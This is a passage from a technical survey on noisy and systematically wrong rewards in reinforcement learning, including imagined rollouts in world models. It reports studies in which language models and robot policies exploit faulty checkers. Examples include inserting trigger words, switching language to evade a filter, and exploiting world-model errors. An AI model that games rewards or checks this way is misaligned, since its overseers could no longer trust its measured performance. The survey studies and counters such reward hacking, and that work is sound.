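1. Buy cheap and careful scores for the same sample of situations and compare them by type, such as glass cups or placements with a hidden edge. If single cheap scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 of them per type reveal a shift of about 0.4 points. Where such a shift exists, more cheap labels will not remove it.
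2. If people will score every rollout directly, have two raters score a pilot set, estimate S and V, and buy the noisy labels if 1 + S/V is below the price ratio. Pay for a second rating per rollout only if fS₁ is more than 2V, with f measured in units of the price of one rating.
3. If the labels will train a reward model, start with one label for each of many different situations. Repeat labels where situations are expensive to produce, or where the model strongly contradicts the label it received.
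4. Train one reward model on cheap labels, one on clean labels and one on a mixture, all for the same money, and compare them on clean labels that none of them has seen. Do this at two or three budget sizes, because the best choice can flip as the budget grows.
5. Train a policy with each of the two best reward models and compare the policies' real returns before spending the rest of the budget.

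## Random and systematic reward errors in experiments

In theory, noise drawn afresh for each reward slows learning, while a bias can change what the policy learns. The cleanest experimental comparisons of the two come from language models trained with automatic checkers, because a researcher can corrupt the checker, train on the corrupted rewards and still measure true accuracy with the original checker. None of these experiments involves a learned dynamics model, so applying their results to imagined rollouts is an inference.

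### Injected errors in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained language models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generates the questions, so the models are unlikely to have seen them before, and it can check every answer exactly. They trained the two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps each with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four answers per question. With a correct checker, accuracy during training rose from about 20% to about 90%.

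Egashira and colleagues then corrupted the checker in a different way for each run. In the runs with random errors, it rejected 20% or 50% of correct answers, or accepted the same share of wrong ones. In the runs with systematic false negatives, it rejected correct answers with the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula, or those without it. In the runs with systematic false positives, it accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, or any wrong answer close enough to the right one. The table gives the accuracy of single attempts (pass@1) on 500 new questions after training.

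| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
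| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect as a delay, but when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. The experiment does not show whether longer training would have closed that gap.

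A policy can often avoid a systematic false negative by changing the format of its answers. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Because only correct answers could earn a reward, both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. Changing the format would not help if the checker rejected every answer to one type of question.

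False positives let the policy earn rewards without solving the problem. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every answer by about step 50. If all four answers to a question receive a reward of 1, subtracting their mean leaves zero for each, so the policy learns nothing from them and accuracy stops rising.

Models on such a plateau could still solve the questions, but training had not made their correct answers reliable. After training with "Certainly" as the trigger, Qwen solved 90.0% of the questions at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training with the correct checker.

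When the trigger was "python", the models did lose the ability. They learned to write Python-like code, which they could not run, and then to make up its output. In one example, the correct answer was 79.637 and the invented output was −33.054. Even with 16 attempts, Qwen solved only 4.0% of the questions.

The same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a version of OLMo with 32 billion parameters.

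### Why the initial error rate does not predict the outcome

Both trigger words earn the same false reward, but "Certainly" fits easily at the start of a correct solution, while "python" brings with it a way of answering that fails. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the conditional advantage of a trigger t,

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain t,

where A* is the advantage computed from the true rewards, standardised within each group of answers. Suppose two of four answers are right, so that right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, C is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

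To test whether C predicts the outcome, the researchers sampled 10,240 answers from OLMo before training and selected three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the answers. They trained one model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive C and one for each phrase in a random quarter of the 119 with a negative C. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
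|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The two phrases with a negative C have almost the same C but opposite outcomes. "Reason step by" was common enough for the false reward to reinforce it early, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, correct answers without it also earned rewards, and the phrase died out. Phrases with a positive C spread even when they were rare, because the true reward also favoured answers that contained them, and accuracy then levelled off.

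The false-positive rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how much reward errors will harm a model. The "Reason step by" error rewarded roughly 13% of wrong answers at first and destroyed the model's accuracy, while random errors that rewarded 50% of wrong answers lowered the same model's accuracy by about 6 points.

In another test, the checker accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. The models did worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides, even though only half the range of wrong answers earned a reward. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors teach the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

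The outcome also depends on what the model tends to write. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did no harm. Rewarding near misses had only caused plateaus in the two main models, but it made this one collapse unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%.

A trigger must also earn more reward than honest answers to take over. When "python" earned its false reward only 80% of the time, neither main model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger. *Checking the Checkers* attributes this to the conditional advantage, C, being too low, but C depends only on the true rewards and does not change with how often the trigger earns its false reward.

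Comparing average rewards explains this better. A wrong answer with the trigger receives 0.5 on average, while honest answers start at about 0.2 and can reach about 0.9. If arithmetic improves before the trigger spreads, honest answers soon receive more. At 80%, they receive more only late and by a small margin, and at 100% they never do.

Egashira and colleagues also tried alternating between the corrupted and the correct checker. With the correct one every tenth step, training that had previously plateaued was only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required the correct one every second step. In most cases the trigger remained in the answers. Once every answer contains it, the corrupted checker gives them all the same reward, so the model learns only from the steps with the correct checker.

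### The dispute over random noise

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim of robustness in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. With 40% of problems reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Training failed at 50%, where the rewards carry no information.

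This agrees with the earlier algebra. Reversing 40% of the rewards gives J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the average update is shorter but still points in the right direction. The reversals also behaved like fresh noise, because training did not need to repeat a problem and so did not reinforce the same error twice. The published curves cover 150 steps of 128 questions, which is at most 19,200 questions, or about a third of the problems.

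Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, since it also did much worse than Qwen with correct rewards. J describes only the average update, and noise in individual updates more easily overwhelms a model that learns little from each batch.

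Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors in individual answers to have little effect. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment on code that found the opposite. Flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups left the best result within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual rewards led to a drop of 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Standardising rewards within a group may explain this difference. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong. Flipping all four rewards changes them from zeros to ones, and the advantages remain zero. Flipping only one reward gives the corresponding wrong answer an advantage of about 1.7, so the update reinforces it.

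*Rate or Fate?* tested its theory by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. The base model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The experiment flipped unit-test results at fixed rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Final accuracy | Gain in points | Gain expected from initial speed |
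|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 | −0.5 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the paper's formula, in which learning speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the observed rewards. It uses the starting accuracy of 12.8% and scales the speeds so that the clean run gains 8 points.

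The formula explains why false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. When most answers are wrong, accepting 70% of the wrong ones makes the rewards vary much more than rejecting 70% of the right ones does. GRPO divides by this variation, so false positives shrink its updates more. The paper instead cites its formula for the late stage of training, but that formula predicts faster learning with false positives alone, the opposite of what the experiment found.

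For J = −0.1, the calculation predicts a loss of half a point, but accuracy fell almost to zero. One possible cause, according to the paper, is that the failing model wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and earned nothing. The sign of J predicted the direction of every change, but neither J nor the formula predicted the size of this one.

The experiment also does not settle the paper's main claim that noise with a positive J leaves the final accuracy unchanged. After 1,410 steps, the noisy runs were still 2 to 6 points below the clean one. A project with a fixed computing budget would therefore get a worse policy from noisy rewards than from clean ones.

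Random flips can also cause much larger losses than this. *Checking the Checkers* reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. According to the earlier formula for the odds of a correct result, the KL penalty alone would lower the final accuracy.

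### Wrong labels and random flips

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, but it studies a different error. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose answer key was one of the model's own wrong answers. An earlier experiment had found training on such answers almost harmless. Zhu and Kang rechecked its data and excluded 16.4% of the problems because the supposedly wrong answers were right.

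On the remaining 12,769 problems, training with wrong answer keys gave accuracies 8.5 to 10 points lower than training with correct ones, no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

Zhu and Kang call these labels noisy, but they are a bias in the sense used here, because the model went through the data three times and each wrong key gave the same wrong reward every time. With a wrong key, a correct answer never earns a reward, so the false-negative rate is 1 and J is negative. By the theory in *Rate or Fate?*, accuracy should therefore have fallen towards zero. But the model did slightly better on the test problems than before training, with a single attempt at each. This is probably because the wrong answer to one problem earns nothing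 on the next, so no single trick worked everywhere the way "python" did.

Random keys did more damage. When the key was a random integer between 1 and 1,000, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. With such keys, almost every rewarded answer is a wrong one that matches the key by chance. If one of 16 answers matches, standardising the rewards gives it an advantage of 3.9 and gives the other 15, including any correct ones, an advantage of −0.26. Such updates may be enough to explain the decline.

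Human errors had a similar effect to the model's errors. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 62% of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on corrected ones.

When half of the mathematics answer keys were wrong, none of five alternatives to plain GRPO improved accuracy by more than 2 points on all tests. One of them was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, for which Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. This correction assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, but a wrong key rewards one particular wrong answer.

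*Checking the Checkers*, which compares 58 studies, concludes that Lv and colleagues disagree with Zhu and Kang mainly because the two groups tested different kinds of error. The details of their experiments support this, since one group's errors were new each time and had no pattern to learn, while the other's were fixed and matched the model's existing mistakes.

However, the synthesis also lists these wrong keys among the errors that a policy cannot exploit, and the training records contradict this. Zhu and Kang found that the average training reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, and they attribute the difference to the model exploiting its own mistakes. Part of the difference comes from their choice of problems, which the model had already failed to solve, but the model still earned those rewards through the errors.

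With this correction, a reward error does harm when the policy can exploit it to raise its reward at the expense of the true reward. The damage is greatest when one behaviour earns the false reward on every input, as with "python", and more limited when each input needs its own mistake, as with the wrong keys.

The effect of a checker's errors also depends on what the policy can find when nobody introduced those errors on purpose. *Checking the Checkers* describes a language-model judge that accepted generic opening phrases. After training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a separate experiment with eight deliberately biased judges, policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of the biases and never exploited the other two.

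Some errors raise the reward without doing harm. In one study, incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on new problems. The false rewards also did not become more common over 800 steps.

The evidence for this pattern is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and several important results rest on a single run. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen some of the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The arithmetic experiment avoids this risk because its questions are newly generated.

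### Errors that help

A reward can be systematically wrong and still improve the policy. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Each phrase added 0.025 to the reward, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 70.21%, almost as high as with correct rewards.

The improvement did not last. As training continued, the model kept re-examining its solutions until it ran out of space before giving an answer. More frequent use of the phrases was at first associated with higher true accuracy, but the policy came to use them so often that this was no longer the case. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have kept most of the benefit, but finding the peak requires measuring true accuracy.

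The same phrases helped more reliably as a small addition to another reward. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer open-ended questions, using reward models that chose the better of two responses 65%, 75% or 85% of the time. The policies trained with the 75% and 85% models performed about equally well, but the one trained with the 65% model was clearly worse. When GPT-4o compared responses, the policy trained with the 85% model had a net advantage of 25 percentage points over the one trained with the 65% model.

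Lv and colleagues then added a tenth of the phrase reward whenever the reward model gave a response a low score. This cut the advantage from 25 points to 8. The addition is itself a bias, but it partly offsets a weak reward model's false negatives. It does not offset false positives, and Lv and colleagues leave open how to correct those.

*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Proposed explanations for Qwen's gain include clipping that strengthens the model's existing tendencies and test problems that the model had already seen. The cause is still unsettled, so the result is weak evidence that models can learn from random rewards.

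In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Anqi Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that offline methods, which learn from fixed recordings, learned good policies on many standard datasets even when every reward was zero or had the wrong sign. They attribute this to pessimism, which discourages the policy from leaving the recorded data, combined with datasets that contain mostly sensible behaviour.

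Suppose the robot arm's recordings contain only careful placements and the method assigns a low value to any unfamiliar movement. Even if all rewards are zero, imitating a recorded placement still has a higher value than trying something new, so the arm places cups carefully. But if the recordings also contained many careless placements, rewards with the wrong sign would lead the policy to prefer those.

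### From checkers to imagined rollouts

A trained reward model's errors are fixed, so they resemble the systematic errors in these experiments more than the random flips. When the model scores a bad placement too high, the error is like a checker's false positive.

The plateaus arose because a checker's reward cannot exceed 1, so there was nothing more to gain once every answer earned it. The outcome may differ with a reward model that predicts a score without an upper limit. It may keep rewarding ever larger errors, and a plateau could turn into a decline.

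Second, REINFORCE can only strengthen actions the policy has tried, which is why rare triggers often died out. A method that differentiates through the reward model follows the slope of its score, so it may move towards an error the policy has never reached.

Third, a language model starts with habits from pretraining, and these largely determined which triggers it found. A robot policy that starts from random movements has different habits. A policy that starts by imitating people, as Dreamer 4's did, is probably closer to the language models in this respect.

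The DreamSmooth experiments provide some evidence from agents that train in imagination. The false alarms in Crafter correspond to a checker's false positives, and the missed rewards in RoboDesk correspond to its false negatives. Both kinds of error were associated with worse policies.

A more direct test would inject errors with equal mean squared error into the rewards of a Dreamer-type agent in a simulator that computes the true reward. One group of agents could receive fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 at every imagined step, for a mean squared error of 0.09. A second group could receive 3 extra points in 1% of the states that the initial policy visits, also for a mean squared error of 0.09. If the agents in the second group learn to stay in those states, the mean squared error on their own rollouts rises to 9, while the first group's error stays at 0.09.

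## Finding and limiting reward errors on imagined states

The reward model learns from people's labels of real placements, but in imagination training it scores states that the dynamics model predicts. Some of these states could never occur. For example, a dynamics model that smooths out collisions may predict a cup standing half inside the edge of the shelf. No label covers such a placement, but the reward model still scores it, and the policy learns from that score.

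### Rewards for impossible states

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studied this problem in a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship fires bullets at three targets, and each shot subtracts 1 point. Hitting the middle of a target earns 20 points and hitting it elsewhere earns 10. The explosion shows which kind of hit it was.

The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next image from a window of 7 × 5 pixels around it. For some pixels of a target, this window is too small to include the approaching bullet, so the model predicts a distorted explosion. The most useful reward for this image is 20, because the bullet did hit the middle of the target. The real game never shows such an image, so the reward model cannot learn this value from more real data. Even a reward function that is correct in every real state may assign the distorted image a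 reward of zero.

Lemma 1 avoids this problem by assuming smooth rewards, so that nearby states have similar rewards. In Shooter, however, a few wrong pixels can make the difference between a reward of 20 and 0.

Talvitie's solution starts from a different error bound. Run the environment and the dynamics model in parallel from the same state with the same actions, and let s_t be the real state and z_t the imagined one. The average error in the predicted return over T steps is at most the average of

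|r(s₁, a₁) − r̂(z₁, a₁)| + γ|r(s₂, a₂) − r̂(z₂, a₂)| + … + γᵀ⁻¹|r(s_T, a_T) − r̂(z_T, a_T)|.

Talvitie calls this the hallucinated reward error. It has no separate term for dynamics error, so if the reward model gives the distorted explosion 20 points, that step adds nothing to the error even though the image is wrong. The usual bound counts the maximum reward as error for every wrong state, and Talvitie proves that the bound based on hallucinated reward error is never larger. The proof requires a deterministic environment and a "blind" policy, whose actions do not depend on the states it reaches.

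The bound suggests training the reward model on imagined states. To do this, researchers can replay recorded actions in the dynamics model and pair each imagined state with the reward that the environment gave at the same step. For the robot arm, this would pair the imagined picture of a placement with the score a person already gave the real one, so it needs no new labels.

Talvitie tested this with a planner that tries 50 random rollouts of 20 steps for each possible action. When the window was too small, the planner failed with a hand-written reward function that was correct in every real state, and it did poorly with a reward model trained on real states. With a reward model trained on imagined states, it did about as well as with a perfect dynamics model. The dynamics model in these runs had also learned from its own rollouts. In another version of the game, the middle of each target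 moved in a way the model could not predict. Training the reward model on imagined states then let even a planner with an ordinary dynamics model do better than random play.

These results come from one small game. A policy trained in imagination reacts to what it sees, so it would soon choose different actions in the two runs, which is why the method has to replay recorded actions. Drift also limits what the reward model can learn from the pairs. If the same imagined picture follows from 20-point hits half of the time and from misses the other half, the reward model learns to predict 10 points for it. Because the training pairs depend on the dynamics model's particular mistakes, the reward model needs refitting whenever the dynamics model changes.

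### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Reward errors can mislead a planner even if they average zero. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the reward model scores each with an error that is independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error, so it overestimates that plan's reward by about 3.2 on average. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 plans and 4.9 with a million.

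If the plans differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score still helps, but the gain in true return is smaller than the gain in score. Suppose the true returns and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and σ. The highest of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24√(τ² + σ²) above the mean, and a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that advantage comes from higher true return. If τ and σ are both 1, the chosen plan's score is on average 4.6 points above the mean, but its true return is only 2.3 points above.

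In this simple case, considering more plans never lowers the expected real return. It can lower it if errors are larger for unfamiliar plans. Suppose 99% of plans have a real return of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% lead to unfamiliar states, where the real return is −2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. A planner that compares 10 plans picks an unfamiliar one about 2% of the time. With 1,000 plans, it does so about 77% of the time, and its average real return falls to about −1.5.

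Repeated policy updates have the same effect more gradually, because a fixed reward model repeats its overestimates at every update. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each plan's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales. For the normal distributions above, this raises the average true return by τ²/β and the average overestimate by σ²/β, so halving β doubles both increases.

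Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this over-optimisation in language models in 2023, with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As they optimised answers against smaller models trained on its labels, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

d(a − bd),

where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL distance from the original policy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). According to Coste and colleagues, larger reward models and more training data reduced this over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

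*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines errors in the dynamics model. It calls a dynamics model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment, as in the earlier example, where the real returns were 10 and 8.1 but the imagined returns were 9 and 9.1. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the policy can vary continuously, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same return.

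The proof rests on the fact that if the gradients of the real and imagined returns point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the imagined return and lowers the real one. The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. It does not establish how much such a reversal lowers the real return or whether training would find it. For a relaxed definition with a tolerance, the paper derives a planning horizon within which the model is safe.

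### Exploitation in recent robot experiments

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a video world model to train a vision-language-action (VLA) policy for a real robot arm. The policy turns images and instructions into motor commands. A small network attached to the world model predicts success or failure from the same internal representation as the video.

Existing video models often showed a successful grasp when the real gripper had missed. Liu and colleagues therefore included many near misses in the training data, with roughly 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task. In three tests, the outcome in the predicted video matched the real outcome in 90% to 92% of cases. This fell to between 54% and 66% without the near misses, and to between 68% and 80% without the reward predictor. Learning to predict rewards therefore also improved the video.

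The real tasks were placing a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan. The table shows how often the policy succeeded.

| Task | Before imagination training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

In the cube task, the policy exploited an error after the first round by moving in front of the cube, a movement the world model did not simulate accurately. Liu and colleagues added real rollouts from this policy to the data and retrained the world model. They then trained a new policy from the original starting point, and it pushed more precisely. They give an example of the exploit but do not report how often it occurred.

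The second round added only four successes in 30 attempts on each task, which could be chance. The total gains, from 4 to 15 successes and from 8 to 16, are more convincing. The experiment also did not compare the new policy's rollouts with the same amount of extra data from the old policy, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from using the new policy.

The reward predictor agreed with the real outcome in 78% of test cases for the cube and 94% for the cup, so the exploit appeared in the task with the less accurate reward. But in a simulated task, accuracy on a fixed test set did not reliably predict policy success. A general vision-language model judged only 58% of outcomes correctly, compared with 90% for the built-in predictor, yet policies trained on the two rewards reached similar success rates of 88.0% and 91.9%. However, the accuracy and success comparisons may have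 used different versions of the judge.

A reward model can also fail completely. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy only on yes-or-no rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. In a nut-assembly example, the model predicted success too early. By contrast, in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), a reward model that was weaker on one group of tasks limited the gains from imagination training but did not eliminate them.

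Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured how selecting trajectories by imagined reward affects individual choices. For each of 384 starting states in simulated robot tasks, they compared an existing short trajectory with four alternatives, using a reward model to score an imagined video of each. An alternative scored highest in 310 cases, but in 219 of these it was worse than the existing trajectory when executed. Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the good replacements gained more than the bad ones lost.

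### Locating the error

Developers can separate the sources of error by using real trajectories from the current policy. Suppose the robot arm's policy performs very well in imagined trajectories but worse than expected in real use. Every placement takes the same number of steps, so we can compare average scores instead of returns. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Label a fresh sample.** Run the current policy on the real arm 200 times and have people who can see the whole shelf score each placement. Keep these labels out of training until the diagnosis is complete. The average score is 6.0.
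2. **Compare imagined and real returns.** Generate imagined rollouts from the same 200 starting states. The reward model gives them an average of 8.4, so the return gap is 2.4 points.
3. **Rescore the real trajectories.** Have the reward model score recordings of the 200 real placements. Its average is 7.1, which is 1.1 points too high. The dynamics model played no part in these scores, so this is reward error. The remaining 1.3 points appear only on imagined states.
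4. **Estimate label noise.** Have a second person independently score 50 of the placements. If the two people's scores differ with a standard deviation of 2.1, the noise in a single score is 2.1/√2, or about 1.5. Next, subtract each label from the reward model's score to get a residual. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 2.0, their variance is 4.0. Label noise explains about 2.2 of that, and the rest is variation in the reward model's own error. Noise cannot explain the average residual of 1.1, which has a standard error of only 0.14.
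5. **Look for features that the policy is increasing.** The gripper hides the edge of the shelf in 40% of the new placements, compared with 10% of the training data. The average residual is 2.3 points when the edge is hidden and 0.3 otherwise. Together these give 0.4 × 2.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.1. With the edge hidden in only 10% of placements, the average would have been 0.5, so the policy has more than doubled the overestimate by hiding the edge more often.

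The 1.3 points left over in step 3 can have two causes. The dynamics model may predict placements that are too good, or the reward model may make larger errors on imagined states than on real ones. To tell these apart, people can score the imagined videos if the images are clear enough.

| | Average score from people | Average score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Real placements | 6.0 | 7.1 |
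| Imagined placements | 6.5 | 8.4 |

People rate the imagined placements 0.5 points higher than the real ones, so the dynamics model is slightly optimistic. The reward model overrates real placements by 1.1 points and imagined ones by 1.9. The extra 0.8 points come from the interaction between the two models that Talvitie's training method is meant to reduce.

Kong and colleagues made a similar comparison between imagined and real videos. Their reward model identified the best of the five trajectories 33% of the time from imagined videos and 51% of the time from recordings of the real executions. Given only the starting image, the instruction and the actions, it was right 30% of the time. Better video prediction would therefore help, but the reward model would still often be wrong.

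The diagnosis depends on labels that don't share the training labels' bias. If the people in step 1 used the same camera as the original raters, they would also overrate placements with a hidden edge, and the residuals would not reveal this bias. Comparing two such raters in step 4 would not reveal it either, because a shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Selection can also distort the diagnosis. The placements with the largest residuals tend to be ones whose labels were too low by chance, so they need a second label before anyone treats them as examples of reward error. A search through many features will usually turn up some accidental correlations, and a new sample of placements can show which correlations are real.

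### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | Fitted error from label noise and scarce examples | Bias in the labels |
| New labels on the current policy's states | Errors that the policy has begun to exploit | Bias in the labels, and errors that the next policy finds |
| Reward training on imagined states | Reward errors caused by distorted predictions | Bias in the labels |
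| Pessimistic scores from an ensemble | Overestimates on which the members disagree | Errors that all members share |
| Shorter rollouts | Drift, and reward errors that drift causes | Reward errors on real states, and errors in the value function |
| Better instructions, different labellers or another camera | Bias in the labels | Label noise and dynamics error |

In the example, a second camera would be the best thing to buy first. If correct labels reduced the overestimate for hidden edges from 2.3 points to 0.3, the average reward error on real placements would fall from 1.1 to 0.3. Better instructions would help if raters could see the edge but ignored it, and different labellers would help if the original ones had an unusual preference.

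As the policy changes, the reward model continues to need new labels on the current policy's states. After a correction, the policy may find another overrated type of placement that was before too rare to matter. Liu and colleagues ran two rounds of this cycle, which shows how it works but not how many rounds it takes before new exploits stop appearing.

An ensemble can lower scores where its members disagree. In 2024, Coste and colleagues tested two pessimistic rules with five reward models. One uses the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracts a multiple λ of their variance from their average. If the scores are 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, the lowest is 3, so the first rule gives 3. The average is 7 and the variance is 4, so the second rule with λ = 0.5 gives 5.

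When used to select the best of many answers, both rules prevented over-optimisation even with 25% of the labels reversed, where averaging had failed. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

Neither rule can lower an overestimate that all five models share. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, but if every rater overrates hidden edges, all the models will learn the same wrong score. Models trained on labels from different cameras could give different scores, which would reveal the error.

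Pessimism can also account for dynamics error. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) consider all dynamics within the model's range of uncertainty and compute the lowest return a policy could have under any of them. Their method finally outputs the policy for which this lowest return is highest. But they assume a known reward, so the method doesn't protect against an overrated placement.

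Some recent robot methods limit how much unreliable predictions affect the policy. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes keeping imagined rollouts short and the policy close to its pretrained version. *HaWMPO* (2026) adjusts the imagined rewards according to an estimate of how unreliable the predicted video is. Such an estimate can catch a cup that passes through the shelf, but not a realistic picture of a badly placed cup to which the reward model gives too high a reward. *WoVR+* notes that most existing methods address only one reliability problem at a time.

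Kong and colleagues instead trained an "auditor" on pairs of imagined videos and real executions to recognise cases where the reward model gave a high score but the execution was poor. With the auditor and a minimum required advantage, the system made 111 replacements instead of 310, and the share that made things worse fell from 71% to 53%. Average trajectory quality stayed the same, but policies trained on the selected trajectories succeeded in 76.3% of attempts, compared with 74.2% when using the reward model alone for selection.

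These policies learned by imitating real recordings, so their training could not exploit the auditor's mistakes. A policy trained in imagination could learn to produce states that both the reward model and the auditor wrongly accept. The auditor would then need new real executions from the current policy, just as the reward model needs new labels.
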